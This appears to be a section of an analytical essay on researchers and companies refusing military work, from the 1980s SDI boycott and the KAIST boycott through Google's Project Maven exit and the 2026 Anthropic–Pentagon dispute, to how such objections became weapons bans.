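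By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In the country's top 20 physics departments, 57% of the faculty had signed. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut, one of the organisers, later counted nearly 7,000 signers in more than 110 departments, some of them in chemistry and computer science.

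The SDI office still had far more applicants than it could fund. In the first months of 1986 it received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and had money for only a tenth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The boycott would have had to remove another 2,700 proposals before any grant went unused. The office may have lost some of the best applicants, but its chief scientist, James Ionson, claimed that most signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but Gronlund agreed that many people were still willing to do the work.

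Few of the people closest to the engineering could sign the pledge. Staff at industrial and government laboratories seldom chose who funded their projects, so for some of them signing would have meant promising to resign. About a dozen well-known scientists sponsored a separate letter for staff at these laboratories. It asked Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research and did not commit anyone to refuse funding.

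Many physicists also opposed the system without objecting to research on it. In a random sample of 549 members of the American Physical Society, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 62% opposed deploying it, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research. At least 31% therefore thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction but still supported some of the research. Jack Ruina, a prominent critic of missile defence who had argued against it at the 1964 Pugwash conference, opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he warned against pressing colleagues to turn down research money.

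Congress gave the programme about $1.4 billion for 1985, $2.8 billion for 1986 and $3.2 billion for 1987. Spending kept growing during the boycott, though each year Congress gave less than Reagan had requested. The signers may have helped slow the growth, because they made it hard to claim that scientists supported the plan. But many members of Congress already doubted that the plan would work or worried about its effect on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and they were under pressure to cut the deficit. The record does not show how much of the shortfall was due to the signers.

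British scientists copied the pledge. By November 1986, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that received it had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. No similar Soviet boycott is known. *Harvard Physicists Endorse Anti-Nuke Political Statement* (1983) describes a petition to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, which Soviet scientists joined with colleagues from 42 other countries, but that was an appeal to governments. While American scientists tried to stop their government's programme by publicly refusing its money, Soviet scientists with similar technical doubts advised their government from within. Evgeny Velikhov's group, for example, had advised the Soviet leadership not to copy Reagan's programme.

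### The boycott of a Korean university

AI researchers began by appealing to governments. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control but made no pledge about their own work.

Three years later, some of them threatened to boycott a university. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) cites local media reports that the centre would develop software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked KAIST for an explanation in early March and got no answer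 for weeks.

In early April Walsh and more than 50 colleagues in 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit it, host its staff or join its research until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST replied within hours that it had no such plans, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Walsh at first told Times Higher Education that this left some questions unanswered (*Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*), but the boycotters accepted KAIST's assurances and called off the boycott on 9 April.

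The boycott worked quickly because KAIST needed the people boycotting it. A research university depends on foreign visitors, joint papers and its reputation, whereas the SDI office had ten applicants for every grant. The boycotters also risked little by making the threat, because each could find other partners.

It is less clear what KAIST gave up. Walsh had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons, but KAIST denied ever intending to build any. If the denial was true, the boycott changed only what KAIST said in public. The boycotters had not demanded that the centre close, and KAIST remained free to develop human-controlled weapons. No one arranged to inspect its work. The boycott also put no pressure on South Korea's main rival, since North Korean weapons laboratories have few foreign partners to lose.

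### The pledge of 2018

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute launched a pledge whose signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed by the launch, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The organisers announced the pledge at a conference in Stockholm that draws over 5,000 AI researchers, so the signers would have been a minority even there.

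Conn explains that the organisers did not count human-controlled drones, or systems that only defend against other weapons, as lethal autonomous weapons. A signer could therefore work on a ship's missile defence, the ICRC's standard example of an autonomous weapon.

The pledge had signers in 90 countries, but the launch figures do not show how many worked in China or Russia. All the people and organisations that Conn names came from Europe, North America or Australia. Signing also meant something different in each country. China was among the 26 states that then backed some kind of ban, so a Chinese signer could claim to support official policy, although China defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Russia opposed a ban, as did the United States, Britain, France and Israel, according to UNA-UK, a British group that campaigns for the United Nations. A Russian engineer who signed would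 have been contradicting the government, so such a signature would be rarer but more informative.

Several prominent signers now work for or run companies with military customers. Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* lists Google DeepMind, its head, Demis Hassabis, and Google's Jeff Dean among the signers. In February 2025, Google dropped its own promise not to develop AI for weapons. That July, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to several AI companies, including Google and xAI, which is run by another signer, Elon Musk.

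These contracts covered many uses of AI besides weapons, so they do not prove that anyone broke the pledge. A signer who improves a general model has arguably "supported" an autonomous drone if her employer sells the model to an air force that builds one with it. But the pledge includes no procedure for judging such a case, and nobody has the job of deciding what counts as a breach.

There is no evidence that the pledge left any weapons project short of staff. Max Tegmark, who led the effort as the Institute's president, hoped at the launch that the pledge would stigmatise the weapons. The signers also asked governments for binding rules. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Tegmark said that people's safety and rights should not depend on a company's internal policy and called on lawmakers to act.

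### Robot makers in China and the West

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, an American maker of walking robots, and five other firms publicly pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, Fortune (2022) reported. One of the five was Unitree Robotics of Hangzhou, and it is rare for companies from China and the United States to make the same public promise about weapons, given the rivalry between the two countries. By 2023 Unitree sold more than 60% of the world's four-legged robots, according to an anonymous blog post, *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers* (2026).

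The companies also promised not to help others arm the robots. But they agreed to check customers' intended uses only "when possible", and to "explore" technical features that might make misuse harder. The Independent's *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponise its mechanical humans or dogs* reports that they also said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. If an army bought a robot through a dealer and attached its own rifle, the manufacturer might not have broken the pledge.

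Unitree had faced this problem two months earlier, in August 2022, when a Russian news agency filmed a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher at an arms fair in Moscow. The robot closely resembled Unitree's Go1. Chen Li, a Unitree co-founder, told the South China Morning Post that the company made products only for civilians and did not know of any military use. The company blamed resellers and said it could not trace the robot.

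In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers using a robot dog carrying a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia, and observers thought it looked like one of Unitree's. The anonymous blog post also says that Unitree's robots have appeared in PLA propaganda and that Chinese start-ups come under pressure to supply the armed forces. None of this establishes whether Unitree sold the robots to the PLA, knew who was buying them or helped to arm them. In 2022 Unitree said that a reseller was responsible, and that could be true of the 2024 case as well.

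Sales records, or serial numbers from the robots in the footage, could settle the matter. Without them, American engineers have little reason to treat Unitree's promise as evidence of restraint in China. The promise might have been more credible if the six companies had agreed to publish their military sales, cut off dealers who supply armies, and disable robots that someone had armed. Those steps would have cost the companies money, and a company that planned to sell to an army would have been less willing to agree to them.

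### Whether someone else just does the work

Critics object that a pledge removes only the people with scruples, so the weapon still gets built, by people who are less likely to worry about who gets hurt. The American and Chinese armies did not need Boston Dynamics or Unitree, two of the six companies that made the pledge, to supply armed robots. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, had shown a robot dog carrying a rifle a year earlier, and a Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer displayed armed "robot wolves" in 2024.

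The objection is strongest when careful engineers could make a weapon less bad by staying. Suppose Arvia's most scrupulous engineers would have a 50% chance of building a human veto into a drone, and their replacements would have a 20% chance. The chance of a drone without a veto is then 50% if the scrupulous engineers stay, and 80% if they leave and the project continues. Leaving makes a drone without a veto less likely only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of stopping the project. If the engineers think a drone with a veto is half as bad as one without, leaving reduces the expected harm when that chance is above about 17%, because cancelling the project would also prevent a drone with a veto.

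The argument for staying in weapons work to do good assumes that engineers on the inside have a say, but often they do not. Andrei Sakharov, for example, helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb but had no say in its use. An engineer considering staying for this reason should ask what changes her predecessors managed to make.

Defenders of pledges reply that stigma makes a weapon more expensive even if others can still build it. Higher pay is the smallest part of this. If Belmar's ministry needs 200 engineers at $200,000 a year and stigma forces it to pay a quarter more, the extra cost is $10 million a year, or 1% of a programme's $1 billion annual budget. Universities and companies can lose much more if partners, customers or investors leave. Some foreign investors, for example, had shunned Hanwha because it made cluster munitions, which more than 100 states have banned. In 2020 Hanwha moved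 that business into a separate company. Stigma had made the weapon a burden to Hanwha, but production could continue under another name. A treaty and large investors also backed the stigma against cluster munitions, and no pledge by AI researchers has had that support.

The stigma against AI weapons may be weakening. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, investors have put billions of dollars into companies that openly advertise such weapons, including Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany. Many of these companies' engineers see their work as a defence of democracy, so a colleague's refusal to work on weapons may not embarrass them.

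Stigma also affects rivals unequally. Adenauer had to respond to eighteen professors because he faced an election and a free press, and KAIST responded because it wanted foreign colleagues. A weapons laboratory that works in secret for a government that censors its critics has much less to fear from public criticism or the loss of foreign colleagues. Unitree is more exposed than such a laboratory because it sells to civilians around the world, and foreign buyers could punish it for breaking its pledge if they could prove it had done so.

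## What governments do when researchers refuse

When researchers or their employers refuse military work, a government can accept the limit, buy from someone else, rewrite its contracts so that suppliers have less room to refuse, punish those who refused, or compel them to do the work. Since 2018 American officials have done or threatened all of these in disputes with two AI companies, Google and Anthropic. Their choices affected how much each company lost by refusing and how attractive refusal looked to others.

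### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied the object-recognition software. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not renew its Maven contract when it ended in March 2019.

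The following week Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles. The company would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it would keep working with armed forces on cyber security, training, and search and rescue. In October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and it lacked some of the required certifications.

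Giving up Maven cost Google little. Greene put the contract's value at $9 million, though internal emails showed that managers hoped for up to $250 million a year. Google's parent company had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017, and losing its AI researchers would have hurt it far more than losing this one customer.

The Pentagon accepted Google's decision to leave Maven without penalising the company, and carried on with the programme. Google had given nine months' notice, and there is no public evidence that its departure delayed the work. Palantir, a data-analysis company that openly courts military customers, took over much of it. Google's employees had objected to software that sorted video for human analysts, but by February 2024 Maven was helping American forces find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. A year later the Pentagon was prepared to spend about $1.3 billion on Palantir's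 version.

Google's own restraint lasted less than seven years. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, and on 4 February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, Google's Gemini was the first model it contracted, according to *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. The employees had won the ban by protesting, but Google did not have to consult them before dropping it.

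### The demand for "any lawful use"

Unlike the Google protesters, Anthropic wanted military work. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was the first leading AI developer to put models on the government's classified networks. The armed forces used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and at first the Pentagon accepted this.

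On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", roughly the risk that AI will not do what its users intend. He wanted models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

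A raid six days earlier had added to the tension. American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly using Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei maintained that the company had never objected to particular operations. However, Anthropic itself gave the court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

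On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused two days later. He pointed out that officials were threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

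Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On autonomous weapons, he wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he had offered to help the Pentagon improve it. The refusal to support autonomous weapons was closer to a moratorium than to an abstention pledge, since better technology and suitable safeguards could end it.

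Anthropic's refusal is not known to have blocked any weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, in an autonomous weapon.

### Punishment and two court cases

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal letter of 4 March was narrower and, by the company's account, covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

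Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If the company's estimate is right, the punishment cost it at least ten times as much as losing its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

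| | Designation under military procurement law | Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Judge Rita Lin blocked it on 26 March | The court declined to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |
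| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Lin's injunction and the Washington court's order concerned different designations, and in August Lin noted that the government had been operating under her injunction for more than five months. The Congressional Research Service, however, wrote in April that the Washington court had undone the injunction.

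In her August ruling, Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. But she found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and that it had not given the company proper notice and a chance to respond. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, since Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he declared the company a risk, according to MeriTalk. The government had also kept talking to the company about using its newer Mythos model.

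In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. On this reasoning, a company may say what it likes about autonomous weapons, but the government can blacklist it for writing those views into its contracts.

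Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Seventeen former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported a rehearing. According to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, they argued that the decision governs every defence contractor because no other court can review designations under the 2018 law. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major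 cases since 2018. The Washington designation remained in force going into December 2026.

### Whether a contractor should set military policy

The Pentagon argued that commanders might come to depend on a model and then find it restricted during an urgent mission. Its supporters also objected on democratic grounds. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argues that Anthropic's position would let Amodei, who is unelected and does not answer to the public, decide how the armed forces use AI.

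In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) takes this objection seriously, though he calls the Pentagon's threats disproportionate. He argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the air force a fighter and then choose its missions. He also asks Anthropic's defenders to imagine a later president whose AI supplier refuses to support civil rights enforcement. In his view, the supplier should be free to refuse and the president free to leave, but neither should be able to force the other.

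Henderson's *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?* draws a comparison with volunteer soldiers. Nobody elects them either, and people who dislike how the army might use them are free not to join.

The fighter comparison fits Anthropic's refusal badly in one respect, because Amodei ruled out two kinds of use rather than asking to approve missions. He ruled out one because he thought the product would fail, and manufacturers commonly warn customers against unsafe uses. But the Pentagon had a real reason to worry about dependence. Unlike a fighter, a new version of an AI model might behave differently because its manufacturer has changed its mind.

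Even if Anthropic was entitled to refuse, it could not stop the government from getting the same capability elsewhere. Rozenshtein predicted this a week before the designation, and argued that only restrictions set by legislation would still apply if the government changed suppliers.

### The replacements

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the agreement allowed all lawful uses, and barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said it had tied these limits to the rules in force when it signed, so that later changes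 would not loosen them.

Those rules do not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. OpenAI's contract may have made existing policy harder to relax for its own models, but it lacked the limit that Anthropic had lost its own contract for defending.

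Some employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic. Hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed the open letter in February, more than 30 supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court filing, and Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, resigned over the Pentagon deal. Some customers uninstalled ChatGPT, and on 28 February Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI kept its contract, though it criticised the designation of Anthropic, as Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* notes.

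The Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers by June. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had been moved, and he expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The systems already moved included Palantir's version of Maven. Maven, the programme Google left in 2018, had come to depend on Anthropic, but within months of Anthropic's refusal it was running on other companies' models. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok also joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

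Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude. He had a strong incentive to say so, and no independent comparison is public. The switch must have taken staff time, but nothing published shows what it cost or which missions it delayed.

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. A government with several suppliers is much less vulnerable to a refusal. If each supplier had a 20% chance of refusing some future task, the Pentagon would have a 20% chance of being left without help if it used one supplier, but only a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if it used three that decided independently. The employees who signed the February letter were trying to make those decisions less independent. If all three companies adopted the same limit and kept to it, the chance would be 20% again.

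The government has since used its contracts to make refusal harder. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A supplier that agrees to such terms gives up much of its power to object after a sale.

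### Kapitsa and refusal in Russia

Unlike Anthropic, which could answer its punishment with two lawsuits and a public statement, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa could only write to Stalin. Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for more than a decade when he visited home in 1934 and the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning. They gave him an institute in Moscow, and in August 1945 he joined the committee that ran the atomic bomb project under Lavrenti Beria.

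In letters to Stalin that autumn, Kapitsa compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He also thought Soviet scientists should look for their own, cheaper route to a bomb instead of copying the Americans. He asked to leave, and Stalin released him in December. The following August, Kapitsa lost his institute. He set up a small laboratory at his country house outside Moscow and did not get the institute back until 1955, after Stalin died and the new leaders executed Beria.

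In his letters, Kapitsa objected to Beria's management and the project's strategy, not to the bomb itself. He lost his position without having challenged the state's right to the weapon, which makes his case more revealing about the consequences of refusal. His departure is also poor evidence of moral doubts among Soviet physicists, and foreign colleagues had no reliable way to learn his reasons at the time. The project continued with other physicists, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

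Open dissent is dangerous in Russia again. Several thousand scientists and science journalists signed a letter against the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within two weeks, parliament made it an offence to "discredit" the armed forces and set a maximum sentence of 15 years for spreading what the state considers false information about them.

Many computing specialists left Russia instead. In December 2022 the minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, put the number abroad at about 100,000, or a tenth of the industry's workforce, and said that most of them still worked for Russian companies. Some had left because they opposed the war, others to avoid conscription or to keep a job with a foreign employer that had closed its Russian office. Their departure may have deprived military projects of skilled people, but there is no good public evidence of how many AI researchers in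 Russia have turned down work on weapons.

### Refusal in China

The Chinese government steers AI with plans, money and law. Under its military-civil fusion policy, it encourages civilian companies and universities to share their technology with the PLA. A 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. These powers make refusal risky, though their existence is not evidence of how often officials have to use them.

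The PLA often buys the AI it wants. CSET's February 2026 study of PLA procurement requests shows that the army seeks a wide range of AI and can choose from civilian suppliers as well as the state arms industry. If one company declines to bid, another can, much as OpenAI replaced Anthropic.

Procurement records cannot show how many companies stayed away on purpose. Requests for bids and contract awards show what the PLA wanted and who was willing to supply it. Companies that did not bid are missing from the records, whether they disliked the project, feared American sanctions or were too busy. Declining to bid may be the safest way for a Chinese company to refuse military work, because it does not have to give a reason.

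The PLA's use of a model also does not prove that its developer agreed, because an army can use an openly released model even if the developer refuses. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models. PLA researchers built ChatBIT, the command aid mentioned earlier, on a model from the American company Meta, even though its licence at the time prohibited military use.

Critics of the Chinese government have good reason to be quiet. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Within two weeks they had halted a record share sale by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and Ma largely disappeared from public life. Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon who had exposed the cover-up of the SARS epidemic, spent weeks in detention in 2004 after criticising the army's 1989 killing of protesters. Neither case concerned AI weapons, but an engineer thinking of denouncing a PLA project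 would know what had happened to these more prominent critics.

Chinese companies have publicly refused some military uses. Unitree joined the robot makers' pledge, and in April 2022 the drone maker DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine to help keep its products out of combat. Both armies kept using DJI drones bought through other channels. DJI was refusing foreign armies in a war in which China claimed to be neutral, so its decision is weak evidence of whether it would refuse the PLA. There is no well-documented case of a Chinese AI researcher or company openly turning down the PLA for reasons of conscience. Given the risks, someone could easily have refused without leaving a public trace.

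### When only one side can refuse openly

Researchers in two rival states can hold the same views and still behave differently. Suppose Arvia and Belmar each have 250 engineers qualified to build an autonomous weapon, and each project needs 200. In both countries, 75 of the engineers object. Arvia protects people who refuse, so 60 of the objectors refuse, leaving 190 engineers, ten too few for the project. In Belmar, refusal ends careers, so only five refuse, and the project goes ahead with 245 engineers available.

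Arvians may also underestimate how many engineers in Belmar object. In their own country, four in five objectors refuse openly. If they assume the same of Belmar, they will infer from the five refusals there that only about six engineers object, when 75 do. They may conclude that their counterparts have no scruples and that restraint is pointless. Belmar's 70 silent objectors might have welcomed an agreement, but they cannot safely say so.

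This asymmetry is the strongest reason to fear that a rival will exploit scientists' restraint. Even if researchers in both countries deliberate in similar ways, restraint will be one-sided if only one government lets them act on their conclusions. Yet the American military kept using AI after the refusals by Google and Anthropic. Maven grew after Google left, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in months. Critics sometimes say both that refusal is futile, because someone else will do the work, and that it gives China the advantage. But the more easily others can replace the work a company refuses to do, the less its refusal can help China. The Google and Anthropic cases support the charge of futility much more than the charge of helping China.

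A refusal could harm the refuser's country more if the skill were scarce or if every supplier refused together. Supporters of restraint want refusals to become more effective, but that would also put the country in more danger unless something restrained its rival too.

### Whether refusals can set terms for others

Defenders of open refusal reply that it may mainly affect rules rather than supply. Legislators learn from a public quarrel what the government wants to do with AI, which they would not learn from a quiet contract. After Anthropic's refusal, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed to prohibit both lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation and the use of AI for mass surveillance. A bill by Adam Schiff would give a human commander the final say over any use of force by AI weapons, according to MeriTalk.

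Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The panel's approval did not make the rules law, and members of Congress had taken an interest in autonomous weapons before the dispute. But a legal limit would bind OpenAI, xAI and Palantir as well as Anthropic, which no company's refusal can do.

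The executive branch has moved in the opposite direction. In a June memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. On 20 November he signed an order requiring federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must also withhold any communications that officials consider privileged. The order could make it harder for Congress to learn of the next dispute with a supplier, particularly if that company is less willing than Anthropic to argue in public.

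Influence abroad is even less certain. Chinese engineers can read about Anthropic's refusal, but they can also see that the company lost a government customer over it and that the Pentagon kept using AI. The technical argument may have more influence in China than the example. PLA writers already worry about untrustworthy AI, and some cite Western warnings. A Chinese officer could cite Amodei's judgement that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons without endorsing a company's right to defy its government. The same officer could also treat that unreliability as a problem for Chinese engineers to solve first.

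## How researchers' norms become rules for states

When scientists have helped create a rule that binds states, the process has usually had four steps: experts object to a weapon, voters or officials come to regard it as unacceptable, a government gives it up as national policy, and other governments agree by treaty to do the same.

Most scientists' objections never become rules for states. The West German physicists of 1957 may have helped turn the public against arming the Bundeswehr with nuclear weapons, but they did not change the government's policy. Oppenheimer's committee could not persuade the president it advised. Other objections lead to a treaty, but the states that would have to give up the most refuse to join it.

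### What makes a ban possible

Lamberth and Scharre explain whether states want a ban by comparing a weapon's military value with its horribleness. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) sets out further conditions for keeping one. States need a clear line between permitted and forbidden conduct, and they must be able to stay on the right side of it in wartime and see whether others do. The chances are better when fewer states have to agree.

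The rule against poison gas is clear because any use of it in battle is a breach. Before the Second World War, states tried to restrict how they used submarines instead of banning them. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship before sinking it lost its main protection, so the rule collapsed once the fighting began. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had much more complicated rules, but only two governments had to agree on them, and they covered what each side built in peacetime rather than what crews did under fire.

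Drafters can make a complicated ban look simple by putting exceptions in its definitions. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions forbids states to use them "under any circumstances", but its definition leaves out several weapons that scatter smaller explosives, including an artillery shell that Australia wanted to keep.

Scharre and Lamberth build on the work of the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Gas is a partial counterexample, because most states have stopped using it even though it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim.

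### How the United States gave up germ weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, learned about American biological weapons in 1963, while working for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, he asked why the United States wanted them. An officer told him they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson came to see this as a reason to get rid of them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, and it had nothing to gain from developing a cheap substitute that others could copy.

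In 1967 Meselson and the biochemist John Edsall sent the White House a petition in which about 5,000 scientists asked for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons and an end to the use of chemical weapons in Vietnam. President Johnson did not change the policy. But in March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress began to ask questions. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, who knew Meselson from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson sent him papers on the subject. The defence secretary asked for a review, and as part of it a panel of the president's science advisers recommended giving up biological weapons. Nixon gave them up on 25 November, saying they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

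The scientists had asked for more than Nixon granted. He kept the stockpile of lethal chemical weapons for retaliation, along with the right to use tear gas and herbicides, and American aircraft went on spraying herbicides in Vietnam until 1971. The scientists made similar moral arguments in each case, but they succeeded against biological weapons, which the armed forces hardly needed, and failed, at least at first, against the weapons already in use. Low military value was therefore probably necessary for their success.

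Doubts about the usefulness of germ weapons had not stopped the United States from keeping them since the 1940s. Field trials in the 1960s had also suggested that they could kill over very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. Meselson's argument gave officials a different way to judge the weapons' value, which was to consider what poorer enemies could do with germs once the Americans had shown them how, as well as what the United States could do. So scientists can influence how a government estimates a weapon's military value, as well as how horrible people think it is. Nixon also had political motives, since the announcement made him look like a peacemaker during an unpopular war.

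Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Scientists had helped to change American policy, and that change helped to produce the treaty. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the most successful arms control agreements, while noting that it has had violators. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Soviet leaders secretly expanded their own biological weapons programme despite the treaty.

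### The ban on blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, lasers were becoming portable and powerful enough to blind soldiers permanently. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC brought together eye doctors, psychiatrists, laser specialists and military officers to study the danger. The doctors explained that a laser could instantly destroy a retina and that no treatment would restore the victim's sight. In October 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

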